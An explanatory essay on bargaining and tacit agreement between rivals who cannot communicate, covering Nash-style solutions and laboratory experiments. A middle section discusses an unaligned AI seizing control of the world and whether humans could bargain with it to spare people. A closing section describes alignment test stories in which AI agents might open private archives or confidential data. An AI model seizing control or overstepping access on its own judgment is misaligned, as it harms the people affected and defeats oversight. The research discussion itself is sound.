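Even if similar agents are willing to cooperate, they must settle on the same compromise. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem among many players who do not know one another's values or circumstances, which together make up a player's *type*. The model assumes that all players start from the same prior over types and that it makes no difference which player has which type. It also assumes that a player's utility is the sum of what every player contributes to it. This fits someone who wants to maximize total happiness, but not someone who cares about average happiness.

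With *n* players, the expected utility of a player of type *t* is:

EU(*t*) = *u*(*t*→*t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) × *u*(*t*′→*t*)

Here *u*(*t*′→*t*) is the utility that a player of type *t*′ produces for type *t*, and *p*(*t*′ | *t*) is the probability that a player of type *t* assigns to any given other player having type *t*′. The sum runs over all types, including *t* itself. When *n* is large, the utility a player produces for itself hardly matters. A compromise then benefits a player if the help it expects from other types outweighs what it loses because players of its own type also compromise. The gain and the loss are each weighted by how common the player believes the relevant types to be.

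Suppose two types of player have the rivals' payoffs, so that each loses 0.30 by compromising and gains 3.70 when the other compromises. If all the players' choices move together, compromise benefits a type that thinks more than about 7.5 per cent of players belong to the other type. A type that expects to find only its own kind would lose by compromising, because it has nobody to trade with.

Treutlein also examines how quickly the gains shrink as each type assigns a lower probability to the other. When players value resources by their square root, the gains fall roughly with the square of that probability, so halving the probability leaves about a quarter of the gains. They fall more slowly with logarithmic values, which the two-rival example assumes, so that example is favourable in this respect as well.

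Treutlein describes stable outcomes using the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's *dependency equilibrium*. This is a shared set of beliefs about how everyone's actions go together, in which each player's action is the best one given what it implies about the others' actions. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation can be such an equilibrium. The concept's weakness is that it allows so many outcomes. Treutlein proves that any outcome that is better for everyone than an ordinary equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. An even split between the rivals therefore qualifies, but so do many lopsided ones, and A cannot tell which of them B would have followed just from the fact that they reason similarly.

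The model also leaves open what the disagreement point should be, since nobody actually negotiates and it is unclear what would count as failing to agree. Another open problem is that some players may do better by abandoning the general compromise and cooperating only among themselves. This can't happen with two rivals, but it would matter in a race with ten.

### Reputation with third parties

Reputation could give A a more ordinary reason to share. If others would deal more readily with a winner that had shared, A would benefit after winning, without having to consider what would have happened had it lost. But to make up fully for an even split, A's reputation would have to bring in about 5,000 units, as much as A gives away. If it brought in 1,000, A's loss from sharing would fall from 0.30 to about 0.22 points, and the dependence A needs would fall from 0.08 to 0.06.

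Third parties could also have made B's conduct depend on A's. They might have condemned B for giving nothing to a side known to share, but not for giving nothing to a side that would also have kept everything. B would then have had a reason to treat the two differently, even if it did not care about A's character. In the race, however, the winner holds nearly everything, so third parties have little power to reward or punish it.

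### Would surviving humans pay for mercy?

A dispute about advanced AI also depends on whether a winner would have kept its part of a bargain. In one possible future, humans build an AI whose goals conflict with theirs, and it takes control of the world. In another, they build an AI that shares their goals, and they go on to settle much of the universe. The dispute is over whether humans in the second future could compensate the AI in the first for leaving people alive.

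Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a way to test whether an AI would have kept its part. Humans who had developed advanced AI safely would run many convincing simulations of societies about to build it, and watch what each AI did after taking over its simulated world. If, before it was clever enough to find out whether it was in a simulation, the AI bound itself to leave humans on Earth alone for at least a billion years, they would give it ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise, they would give it at most a server to run on.

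An AI that had really taken over would not know whether it was in such a simulation. If it spared humans, it would lose one planet if its world was real and gain ten if its world was simulated. If it valued ten planets ten times as much as one, it should spare humans as long as it thought the chance of being in a simulation was more than 1 in 11.

Matolcsi accepts that this is essentially a trade between possible worlds, in which neither side can contact the other. An AI of this kind has linear values, and two rivals with linear values gain nothing from an even split. But here only the AI's values are linear. Many humans care far more about saving Earth than about owning ten more planets, so they can offer ten planets in exchange for Earth. If humans and the AI were equally likely to win, the AI would need a dependence of only a little over 0.10 to gain from this trade. Matolcsi concedes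 that the trade is bad for a total utilitarian, who would fill all ten planets with happy lives.

The post responded to the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who had argued that decision theory would not save humanity from such an AI. Soares replied in the comments that the simulations added nothing to the argument. He said the outcome depended on whether surviving humans would have enough to make mercy worthwhile for the AI, and he doubted they would.

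Part of Soares's doubt was about how many survivors there would be. If the universe constantly splits into branches, as one interpretation of quantum mechanics holds, someone can give humanity a 20 per cent chance of success without believing that it succeeds in 20 per cent of the branches starting from today. The result may already be settled in nearly all of them. Soares estimated that if success required 75 quantum coin tosses to go the right way, the survivors could hardly secure a single star for the losers, even using all their resources. Matolcsi answered that the survivors who help could come from branches that split off much earlier. Soares agreed that such branches would include more survivors, but said they would also include many more doomed populations to rescue.

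Matolcsi and another commenter objected that if the future were so insensitive to small changes, Soares's own work on AI safety could make almost no difference to it. Soares said that 75 was the point at which a bargain could no longer secure a star, not his estimate of the odds. He thought that 75 such changes made fifty years ago would very probably have been enough to save humanity.

Soares also expected competing offers. AIs in other branches might offer the same AI more in exchange for something else, and aliens nearby might buy stored copies of human minds. The prospect of selling copies gives an AI some reason to keep records of the people it kills, but not to keep them alive. Soares thought such buyers might have their own motives, and the results could be stranger and less pleasant than the rescue Matolcsi had in mind.

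Soares changed his mind on one point. He had argued that survivors could not tell which of countless possible AIs had taken over, and so would waste nearly all their payments on AIs that never existed. After a private discussion of terms for a bet, he called that argument "straightforwardly incorrect". If survivors pay AIs with various goals in proportion to how often such AIs arise, each AI can expect its own kind to receive a suitable share. Soares still thought the proposal amounted to a sale to aliens, but he accepted that the share of buyers acting out of obligation was not vanishingly small.

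How much the AI would lose by sparing Earth is also uncertain, because doing so may slow it down. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of range. Allowing for rival alien civilisations, Matolcsi raises the loss to at most one part in a hundred million, and thinks enough people would contribute to make up for it. Oliver Habryka, another commenter, thought this estimate too low, since humans left alive for another year might build a second AI that threatened the first. The proposal also offers little protection during the takeover, when killing people might help the AI to win.

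Habryka added that trade can only multiply what humans achieve by their own efforts, so humans who never keep control in any world have nothing to offer. A commenter who thought the AI was almost certain to win argued that humans could bargain for a share roughly equal to their own small chance of winning. Others replied that a very small share might be enough to keep people alive.

Matolcsi later described the scheme as insurance. Young civilisations that don't yet know whether they will succeed agree, in effect, that the lucky ones will rescue the others. Soares replied that members of such a pool would tend to fail together, so premiums would be high. An insurer has the same problem if all the houses it covers are in one forest.

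Wei Dai, who proposed the updateless rule, doubted that anyone today could bind humans in the distant future to keep their part of the bargain. He compared the attempt to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. People now care little about a hundred-millionth of their wealth, but Dai thought future utilitarians might find good uses for every planet. He also said he no longer fully endorsed his own rule. Matolcsi, too, worried that after a million safe years he might see no reason to give up ten planets for people in a world that wasn't his, and he wanted his promise to hold him to the deal even then. He eventually softened it to a promise to support the scheme unless a serious and so far unknown objection appeared.

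One reply to Dai was that the AI would be uncertain too. If it thought there was an even chance that humans would hand over the planets, sparing people would still gain it five planets on average in the worlds where humans could do so, and it would give up one in the worlds where they couldn't. This calculation assumes that what humans hand over depends on what the AI does. Another commenter questioned whether the AI's decision would also depend on what humans do. An AI has to decide during its takeover or soon afterwards whether to spare people, and it may still be a poor judge then of what humans in another world would do. If those humans know that its decision could not have depended on theirs, they have no strategic reason to hand over any planets. The commenter thought that a clear and binding commitment, made before anyone knew who would win, might solve the problem.

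## Which terms would have been agreed

Even if the winner is satisfied that its rival would have kept its part of the deal, it still has to work out what that part was. An even split is the natural guess when both sides were equally likely to win, but they could have agreed on many other terms, and an even split is a much less natural guess if one side was the favourite.

### Why mutual gain leaves the terms open

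A forum post called *Econ/Game theory question* describes a landowner who cannot build a house unless his neighbour lets him cross a remote strip of land. The right to cross is worth $500,000 to him, and granting it would cost the neighbour $10. Any price in between leaves both better off, so knowing that they would have made a deal hardly narrows down the price.

One commenter proposed the midpoint, $250,005. Another thought the price should depend on which side would lose less by waiting. If a year's delay would cut the right's value to the landowner to $400,000, while the neighbour would lose only about 5 per cent by being paid a year later, the price should be close to $400,000. A third expected the side that could commit itself more convincingly to get nearly all of the gain from the deal.

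The two rivals have the same problem. Suppose one of them had an 80 per cent chance of winning before the race. Without a deal, the favourite's prospects were worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and the underdog's 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. A guaranteed 1,585 units would also be worth 3.2 to the favourite, and a guaranteed 6 units would be worth about 0.8 to the underdog. Both would therefore have accepted any deal that gave the favourite between 1,585 and 9,994 of the 10,000 units.

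An even split falls within this range, since it gives the favourite 3.70 instead of 3.2. But a favourite with probability *p* of winning can expect 4*p* without a deal, which exceeds 3.70 once *p* is above about 0.925. At 95 per cent, for example, the gamble is worth 3.8, so the favourite would refuse an even split and insist on at least 6,310 units. Forethought points out that some deal is possible at any odds short of certainty, but the terms become more lopsided as the favourite's chances rise.

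### The Nash solution

The best-known way to choose one deal from such a range comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, set out conditions that a solution for two rational bargainers should meet:

- *Efficiency*: no available deal is better for both sides.
- *Symmetry*: if the two sides are in mirror-image positions, they gain equally. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
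- *Scale invariance*: the deal does not change if someone measures one side's utility in different units or from a different zero.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if some deals become unavailable but the chosen one does not, it remains the solution.

Only one formula meets all four conditions. It selects the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. If the favourite receives *x* units, the product is:

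(log₁₀ *x* − 3.2) × (log₁₀(10,000 − *x*) − 0.8)

An even split gives 0.50 × 2.90 = 1.45. Giving the favourite 9,000 units raises the product to 0.75 × 2.20 = 1.66, and the maximum, about 1.76, comes at roughly 7,850 units, where the gains are 0.695 and 2.53. To check this, set the derivative to zero, which gives:

*x* × (log₁₀ *x* − 3.2) = (10,000 − *x*) × (log₁₀(10,000 − *x*) − 0.8)

At 7,850, both sides of this equation are close to 5,450. A favourite that won would therefore owe the underdog about 2,150 units, while an underdog that won would owe the favourite 7,850.

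Nash's proof shows where the product comes from. Scale invariance allows all the favourite's gains to be divided by 0.695 and all the underdog's by 2.53. The chosen deal then gives each side a gain of 1, and no other available deal gives a total gain of more than 2. Nash then considers a larger, symmetrical set of deals that allows any split of a total gain of 2. By symmetry and efficiency, the solution to this larger problem is a gain of 1 each. That deal is also available in the real problem, so by the independence condition it must be the solution there too.

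Without the symmetry condition, each side's gain can have its own exponent, which represents that side's bargaining power. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) describes these weighted versions. If the favourite's exponent were twice the underdog's, the favourite would get about 8,640 units. The figure of 7,850 therefore rests on the assumption that the favourite's only advantage was its better odds.

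### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

The independence condition has the awkward consequence that a player can end up worse off when more deals become possible. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) gives a case in which two players each receive 0.7 under the Nash solution. When further deals are added and none are removed, one player's payoff rises to 0.8 and the other's falls to 0.65.

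Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, therefore replaced the condition with monotonicity, which requires that a side not end up worse off when new deals become possible but the other side's best possible result stays the same. With Nash's other three conditions, this leads to a different solution, in which each side gets the same fraction of its greatest possible gain.

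The favourite's best acceptable deal leaves the underdog with about 6 units and gives the favourite a gain of 0.80. The underdog's best leaves the favourite with 1,585, so the underdog gets 8,415, a gain of 3.13. The two fractions match when the favourite receives about 7,400 units:

Favourite: (3.869 − 3.2) ÷ 0.80 = 0.84

Underdog: (3.415 − 0.8) ÷ 3.13 = 0.84

Kıbrıs also mentions a variant that includes deals the other side would refuse when measuring each side's greatest possible gain. Each side's greatest gain would then come from receiving all 10,000 units, and the favourite's share falls slightly, to about 7,250.

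Treutlein prefers the Nash solution, partly because of how it handles more than two parties. Suppose two players share one goal, a third has another, and cooperation produces one extra unit of utility to divide between the goals. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each goal half, as if the pair were a single player, while the Nash solution gives the pair's goal two-thirds. The difference matters little for two rivals, but it would matter if several allies had entered the race on one side.

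### Adding up utilities

A third approach is to choose the deal with the largest total utility. In the example, the total is log₁₀ *x* + log₁₀(10,000 − *x*), which is the logarithm of *x* × (10,000 − *x*). Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the favourite gets 5,000 units.

This answer is the same whatever the odds, because the calculation does not use the disagreement point. The rule can therefore select a deal that one side would have refused, and does so whenever the favourite's chance is above 92.5 per cent. Restricting the rule to acceptable deals solves that problem, but the favourite then gets only the least it would accept. At 95 per cent, it would receive 6,310 units and the underdog would take the whole benefit of the deal.

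Adding utilities also requires a common scale. A side's preferences determine its utilities only up to a choice of units, so doubling all the favourite's utilities represents the same preferences. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would not change, but the sum rule would give the favourite 6,667 units instead of 5,000. To defend 5,000, one has to claim that a tenfold increase in resources is equally good for both rivals, and their choices could not establish this. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, recommends the plain sum for cases where the numbers are meaningful in themselves, such as the amounts people are willing to pay.

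Even people who accept a common scale may not agree on the terms. Kıbrıs describes an egalitarian rule under which both sides gain the same number of points. The favourite cannot gain more than 0.8 points, so the underdog's gain must also be below 0.8, which takes only about 40 units. The favourite keeps the other 9,960. Adding gains and equalising them are both familiar ideas of fairness, but the underdog gets 5,000 units if the gains are added and about 40 if they are equalised.

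### What control over the other side is worth

In *Gains from trade*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) proposed a weighted sum of utilities intended to account for power. It sets each side's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and to 1 at the result that side would get if it controlled all the other side's decisions. The parties then maximise the sum of these rescaled utilities. The more a side would gain from controlling the other, the less each unit of its original utility counts.

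Armstrong gives the example of a trade between a galactic republic and a slug that may own one leaf. The republic would gain at most a leaf by controlling the slug, so the rule multiplies the republic's utility by an enormous number. The slug would gain a galaxy devoted to growing leaves by controlling the republic, so the rule shrinks the slug's utility to almost nothing. The combined total therefore reflects almost only the republic's preferences. Armstrong considers this a merit because a powerful party would never accept a scale that counted both parties equally.

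In the race, a side that controlled the other would be guaranteed all 10,000 units, a gain of 0.8 points for the favourite and 3.2 for the underdog. Each of the favourite's points therefore counts four times as much as each of the underdog's, and the total is largest when the favourite gets 8,000 units. With logarithmic values, Armstrong's rule always gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning. An underdog with a 1 per cent chance would get 100 units, compared with about 150 under the Nash solution. This share is harsh, but the 100 units are worth 2 points to the underdog, whose gamble was worth 0.04.

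Weak parties do much worse under the rule when each party values resources in proportion to their amount. In the comments, Wei Dai described two traders who value resources this way, one owning slightly more than the other. The richer trader would gain slightly less from controlling the poorer one, so its utility gets the larger weight and it receives everything. With the two rivals at 80 per cent, the underdog would likewise give up a one-in-five chance of nearly everything and get nothing in return.

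Armstrong accepted that some parties would lose under a rule that maximises the total, but argued that someone who doesn't know whom they will meet should expect to be on the favoured side half the time and to do better on average. One commenter objected that most parties know roughly how they compare with their likely trading partners. Another gave the example of a trader who expects to meet either someone slightly richer or someone with almost nothing, and who therefore risks losing everything for a tiny gain. Armstrong agreed that such a trader would prefer another solution, and said that the parties could restrict his rule to deals that benefit both. Treutlein considers any compromise that might leave a participant worse off unsuitable, because rational parties would decline to join it.

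Peitler's own solution also adds utilities scaled from 0 to 1, but sets 1 as each side's best result among deals that leave nobody worse off than they would be without a deal. The favourite then gets about 7,960 units.

| Rule, for a favourite with an 80 per cent chance | Favourite's units | Underdog's units | Needs a common scale of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 9,960 | 40 | Yes |
| Armstrong's weighted sum | 8,000 | 2,000 | No |
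| Peitler's normalised sum | 7,960 | 2,040 | No |
| Nash | 7,850 | 2,150 | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 7,400 | 2,600 | No |
| Plain sum | 5,000 | 5,000 | Yes |

The four rules that need no common scale give similar answers, as one would partly expect. Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, observes that Nash's conditions give different results depending on whether one measures gains over no agreement or sacrifices relative to an ideal. He shows that any solution that gives the same result either way must lie between the normalised sum and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Here that range is 7,400 to 7,960 units for the favourite.

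### A forecast or a fair standard

Kıbrıs writes that a bargaining solution can be used either to predict what negotiators will agree or to recommend terms, as an arbitrator would. Nash's paper has traces of both uses, since it presents the solution as what each side should expect to gain and also uses the phrase "fair bargains". One can check a prediction against the outcome of a real negotiation, but not when the deal was never made, so the winner has to decide whether it is looking for a prediction or a recommendation.

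The policy argument supports forecasting the terms the two sides would have agreed. The winner has reason to pay because its rival would have paid a side that was willing to do the same, so the terms that matter are those the rival would have followed. An impartial judge's opinion is relevant only if it would have influenced the rival. Unlike the plain sum, a forecast also cannot produce terms that either side would have rejected.

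Some theoretical work supports using the Nash solution as a forecast. Kıbrıs and Treutlein both describe a model in which two players take turns making offers and lose something by waiting. The model has a single equilibrium, which approaches the Nash solution as the loss from waiting shrinks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, models of this kind give definite results only when two parties are dividing something infinitely divisible. The race roughly fits that description, but real rivals may differ in patience and skill. American patent judges have also objected to experts who cite Nash to justify assuming an even split without showing that his conditions fit the case.

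A forecast also has to include every advantage a side would have had, even an undeserved one. Under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, a party does better when its opponent is more afraid of risk. Suppose the rivals had an even chance of winning the race, but one valued resources by their square root and so was less averse to the gamble than the other. The Nash solution would give the bolder rival about 7,800 units, almost as much as it would have received with an 80 per cent chance of winning if both had been equally cautious.

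After the race, each side has a motive to claim that it was the bold one. Armstrong argued in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (2013) that, under a few assumptions, liars can exploit any bargaining system that reaches efficient deals. A party that exaggerates its boldness in a real negotiation risks losing the deal, but a winner that does so after the race risks nothing, and the winner usually does the calculation. The winner also has a motive to misstate the odds, and may misjudge them even if it is honest.

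A winner that shares because it thinks luck should not decide who gets almost everything also has little reason to reward boldness. It can look for terms that would be fair to both sides. Forethought summarises an argument by the economist John Harsanyi for choosing the largest total utility. He argued that people behind a veil of ignorance who maximised their expected utility would all favour a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. With equal weights, this leads to the even split, even if one rival was the favourite.

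Others have looked for fairness in the bargaining formulas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite argued that many questions of distributive justice have the same structure as Nash's bargaining problem. But in Braithwaite's example of two people, Luke and Matthew, the Nash solution gives Matthew 13/14 and Luke 1/14. Anyone who finds that split unfair is using a standard that is not among Nash's conditions.

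Peitler raises a different objection to using the Nash solution as an arbitrator's standard. If the arbitrator must give one indivisible item to either of two people, the solution recommends tossing a coin and rules out giving the item to either person outright. Yet someone who maximises expected utility cannot strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. Peitler argues that fairness requires the arbitrator to give both people equal consideration, but not necessarily equal prospects. Many people will still think the coin toss is fairer, and Peitler accepts that a public toss may be better if the two people care about how the decision is made.

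The two approaches partly converge when the parties cannot talk. Treutlein argues that similar reasoners can coordinate on a compromise only if it is simple and rests on plausible conditions, so that each can expect the others to find it too. On that view, a standard's appeal is evidence about what the other side would have done. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution is the most likely candidate, noting that searches for it return more than ten times as many papers as searches for its main rival, though this may be partly because Nash is famous and published first. Two rivals whose advisers read the same textbooks can rely on this kind of evidence more than civilisations that have never met.

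The terms also affect how much dependence is needed to make sharing worthwhile for the winner. If the favourite won, the dependence must be at least about 0.11 under the Nash terms and 0.33 under an even split. A favourite that reasons only about policies may therefore have good reason to hand over 2,150 units but not 5,000.

However, it should not hold too strictly to 2,150. Paying 2,600 instead, as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires, lowers the winner's score by less than 0.03 points. If the rival might have had those terms in mind, the more generous policy is worth adopting as long as it would have made the rival at least about 3 percentage points more likely to keep its side of the deal.

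## How people and language models infer an agreement without talking

Two strangers who pick up a table usually take opposite ends without discussing it. *Unwritten rules* (Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2014) calls the reasoning behind this *virtual bargaining*. Each person asks what the two of them would agree to do if they could talk, and does their part if the answer is obvious to both. The winner of the race faces the same task on a much larger scale, and experiments with smaller versions give some idea of when people succeed at it.

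### Predicting a move or imagining a deal

In the Hi-Lo game, two players choose "Hi" or "Lo" without communicating. They get $10 each if both choose Hi, $1 each if both choose Lo, and nothing if their choices differ. Nearly everyone chooses Hi, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why. Suppose each player tries to predict the other's move and choose the best response. To predict the other player, you have to predict her prediction of you, which depends on your prediction of her, and so on without end.

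A virtual bargainer escapes the loop by thinking about agreements. She first picks out those that could hold without enforcement. Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, call an agreement *feasible* if neither player can gain by departing from it at the other's expense. The bargainer then works out which feasible agreement the two players would negotiate, which the theory normally models with the Nash bargaining solution. She does her part as long as both players can identify this agreement and each knows that the other can.

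*Team reasoning* is a rival explanation, in which each player asks what would be best for the group. Players who reason this way also choose Hi, but the two theories can predict different choices when the players' interests conflict. Suppose one option gives the players 10 and 1, and another gives them 5 each. A team that wanted the largest total would choose the first option, but virtual bargainers would choose the second, because the player who gets only 1 from the first wouldn't agree to it. Virtual bargaining also doesn't require the players to think of themselves as a team, so it can apply to enemies.

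The players do need to share the relevant information. Misyak and colleagues imagine a despot and a servant carrying a table with wet paint at one end. If both know about the paint, the servant will take the painted end without a word. If only the servant knows, they may well go to the wrong ends. The same problem could arise for our rivals if both thought that one of them had an 80 per cent chance of winning, but neither knew that the other thought so.

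### The Boobytrap game

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Misyak and Chater added a third option, where a player cooperates and also gives up 1 point to set a trap. The trap does nothing unless the other player defects.

| Your choice | Other cooperates | Other sets a trap | Other defects |
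|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 30 | 30 | Less than 20 |
| Set a trap | 29 | 29 | Slightly less than for cooperating |
| Defect | 40 | −100 | 20 |

A pair of choices is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. Two traps are not an equilibrium, because either player could gain a point by cooperating without one. A player who sets a trap always does slightly worse than if they had cooperated without one. Players who reason this way will expect no traps, so they will both defect and get 20 each.

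Virtual bargainers would like to agree on plain cooperation, which gives each of them 30 points, but either could then defect and gain 10 points at the other's expense. They could instead agree to both set traps, which gives each of them 29 points and would leave a defector with −100. A player could still save a point by not setting the trap, but this wouldn't harm the other player, so the agreement is feasible.

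They can do even better by setting traps only occasionally. If your opponent cooperates without a trap with probability *p*, you can expect 40*p* − 100(1 − *p*) from defecting. When *p* is below 13/14, this is less than the 30 you would get from cooperating. Each player therefore needs to set a trap only slightly more than one time in fourteen, and both can expect nearly 30 points.

Misyak and Chater tested the game on 18 students, who each played 80 simplified rounds and 10 full ones, with a new anonymous partner every time. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, the students defected 92.5 per cent of the time. When only their partner could set a trap, they defected 13.9 per cent of the time. In the full game, they cooperated 69.4 per cent of the time, set a trap 21.7 per cent of the time and defected 8.9 per cent of the time. No full round ended with both players defecting.

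The traps clearly deterred people, but it is less clear why the students set them. They may have been imagining a negotiation, but some may have liked the idea of a defector losing heavily, and others may have chosen partly at random. Misyak and Chater suggest replacing the other player with a coin toss, since people cannot bargain with a coin. If people set just as many traps against the coin, virtual bargaining would be the wrong explanation. They left this test to future work.

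The two rivals face a prisoner's dilemma when they choose their policies before the race. Either side could gain at the other's expense by keeping everything while its rival shares, so sharing isn't feasible in Misyak and Chater's sense. The loser can't threaten the winner with a trap either, because it has only 1 unit left. The theory therefore predicts that both sides will keep everything. This prediction treats the other side's choice as fixed, whereas the policy argument for sharing depends on it varying with one's own.

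### Why firms may collude on price but not on quantity

*Collusion in Bertrand vs. Cournot Competition* (Melkonyan, Zeitoun and Chater, 2017) uses a different test of which agreements are feasible. A player judges each agreement by its *worst payoff*, which is the lower of what she would get if the other player kept to it and what she would get if he did whatever suited him best instead. An agreement is feasible if neither player can improve their worst payoff by changing only their own part.

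In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100. Both receive the lower number, and whoever named the higher one then pays the other $2. A player does best by naming $1 less than the other player whenever the other names more than $1, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to name $1. But a tacit agreement on $100 is safe enough for both to risk, because if one of them undercuts to $99, the other still gets $97.

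Competing firms can reason in a similar way about prices. Suppose two firms have no costs, and each sells 14 units, minus twice its own price, plus the other firm's price. At the Nash equilibrium, each charges 4.67 and earns about 43.6. They would earn 49 each if both charged 7, but a firm that charged 7 would earn only 36.75 if its rival undercut it. The formula in Melkonyan and colleagues gives a price of 5. Each firm then earns 45 if both keep to the agreement, and 43.75 if its rival undercuts it, still slightly more than at the equilibrium.

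Firms that compete by choosing how much to produce have no such protection. Suppose the price is 12 minus the two firms' total output. At the equilibrium, each produces 4 units and earns 16. Each would earn 18 if both produced 3, but if only one cut back to 3, the other would earn the most by expanding to 4.5. The first firm would then earn 13.5, so neither has reason to trust an unspoken agreement to cut output.

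This fits the results of laboratory markets, where participants collude more readily on prices than on quantities. But economists knew of this pattern before Melkonyan and colleagues tried to explain it, so it is only modest support for the theory. Direct evidence from real markets is scarce because unspoken agreements leave no record. The example also shows that a tacit bargain can benefit both parties while harming others, in this case the customers, who pay the higher price and have no part in the imagined negotiation.

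### Tacit commitments and second thoughts

Many tacit agreements require one person to act first and trust the other to follow. Melkonyan, Zeitoun and Chater (2021), in *The Cognitive Foundations of Tacit Commitments*, give the example of a motorist at an isolated petrol station with no police nearby. The attendant decides whether to fill the tank, the motorist decides whether to pay, and the attendant then decides whether to start a fight. The petrol costs the attendant 4, is worth 8 to the motorist, and sells for 6, so an honest sale leaves each of them better off by 2. Each would lose 10 in a fight.

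If the motorist refuses to pay, fighting only adds to the attendant's losses. An attendant who thinks only about what happens next will let the motorist go. The motorist can foresee this and won't pay, so the attendant won't sell the petrol in the first place. Virtual bargaining makes the sale possible because the tacit agreement covers the whole encounter, including what happens if the motorist doesn't pay. The motorist will pay if the chance of a fight is at least 60 per cent, since refusing is then worth no more than 8 − 0.6 × 10 = 2.

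This works only if the attendant doesn't reconsider. Melkonyan and colleagues also model people who imagine a fresh negotiation at every stage. By the last stage, the attendant has nobody left to bargain with and decides not to fight, so the agreement unravels. Likewise, if the winner of the race asks what the two sides would agree to now, it will conclude that it should keep everything. Melkonyan and colleagues show that people can benefit from sticking to their original agreement when others know that they will. They suggest that emotions such as anger help people do so, but a calm winner would still have no new reason to honour the agreement.

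The second example, the Centipede game, involves no threats. Two players take turns, starting with one pile of $1 and another of $4. On each turn, a player either takes the larger pile, which ends the game and leaves the other pile for the opponent, or passes, which doubles both. In a six-turn version, by standard reasoning backwards from the last turn, the first player should take the $4 immediately. If both players always pass, the first gets $256 and the second $64. If the second player instead takes the larger pile on the final turn, the first still gets $32. People in laboratory experiments often pass for much of the game, and some pass almost to the end.

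In the Centipede game, a player whose partner breaks the tacit agreement can still do far better than with no agreement. The two rivals also narrowly fail this test, because their worst payoff from planning to share is 1.85, compared with 2 from planning to keep everything. Melkonyan and colleagues admit that judging agreements by their worst payoff may be too pessimistic, and leave a version with probabilities for later work.

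### Choosing among equally good agreements

Even people who want to cooperate may find several agreements equally attractive. Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues studied this problem in *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans* (2024), using a game in which two players each decide whether to press a button. Pressing takes 2 points from the other player. If exactly one player presses, each receives a bonus of 5, so the one who presses gains 7 and the other gains 3. In the simpler of two experiments, each player gains 1 if neither presses and loses 1 if both do. Both players therefore want exactly one of them to press, but each would rather be the one pressing.

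The players had the same partner for 30 rounds and could not communicate. At the start, the computer assigned red to one of them and blue to the other, and before each round they saw the roll of a coloured die. They could settle on pressing when the die showed their own colour, pressing when it showed their partner's, or taking turns.

In the first experiment, with 118 players in the analysis, the die also had yellow faces. Players pressed 71.8 per cent of the time when the die showed their own colour, 57.6 per cent when it showed yellow and 44.9 per cent when it showed their partner's colour. Exactly one player pressed in 47.5 per cent of pairs in the first round and 67.8 per cent in the last, compared with about 50 per cent if everyone had pressed at random half the time.

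The second experiment had 126 players and three versions of the die. In 29 pairs, the players followed matching strategies for at least 24 of the 30 rounds. Nine of these pairs used the colours and nine took turns. In the other eleven, one player always pressed and the other never did, so the same person got the larger share for most of the game, even though the players had started out as equals.

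A statistical model of people looking for a tacit agreement predicted 73.6 per cent of choices in the second experiment, while a model of simple learning from rewards predicted 59.7 per cent. But the players had many rounds to watch their partners and adjust, whereas the rivals race only once. The stakes were also small. Players could earn a bonus of at most £2, and the students in the Boobytrap experiment could earn at most £7. People who honour a tacit agreement when so little is at stake may not do so when it means giving up half of everything they own.

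### When people would agree to break a rule

If you spend all Friday helping your manager with an emergency, you may feel free to hand in your weekly report late, because you are confident that she would agree. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose in *When rules are over-ruled* (2024) that people often decide whether to break a rule in this way. They tested the idea with strange stories, so that participants could not simply repeat an earlier judgement. In one, a stranger offers a man called Hank $1 million to paint his neighbour's house blue.

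The usual rule is to leave other people's property alone. But a million dollars is enough to repaint the house and make the neighbour rich, so the neighbour would probably agree if Hank offered to share the money. Levine and colleagues conclude that neither fixed rules nor a comparison of total costs and benefits can explain participants' judgements. They claim only that people sometimes imagine a negotiation, and that the participants' culture accepts this as a way of deciding.

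### Asking language models to negotiate for absent people

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, applied the same idea to AI systems. *Contractualism* is the view that people should act on terms that everyone affected would agree to. Working out those terms can take a lot of time and information, so they recommend approximations that require less of both. An AI system might follow a familiar rule in ordinary cases and simulate a negotiation only when a case is unusual and a lot is at stake. More formally, it should choose the method with the highest expected mutual benefit, measured by Nash's product of gains, after subtracting a penalty for the resources the method uses.

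The team developed its prompts on 130 stories about Hank, whose neighbour is now on holiday and out of reach. It then tested four language models on 240 stories about AI agents. In the hard half, breaking a rule would benefit everyone, including the person whom the rule protects. In one such story, an AI assistant can save its team's $1.2 million bonus by retrieving a work email from the private archive of a colleague, Chloe. She is away and would also benefit. In the easy half, breaking the rule would do serious harm for little gain. For example, an assistant could save its user about 15 minutes by opening a file of confidential genetic data.

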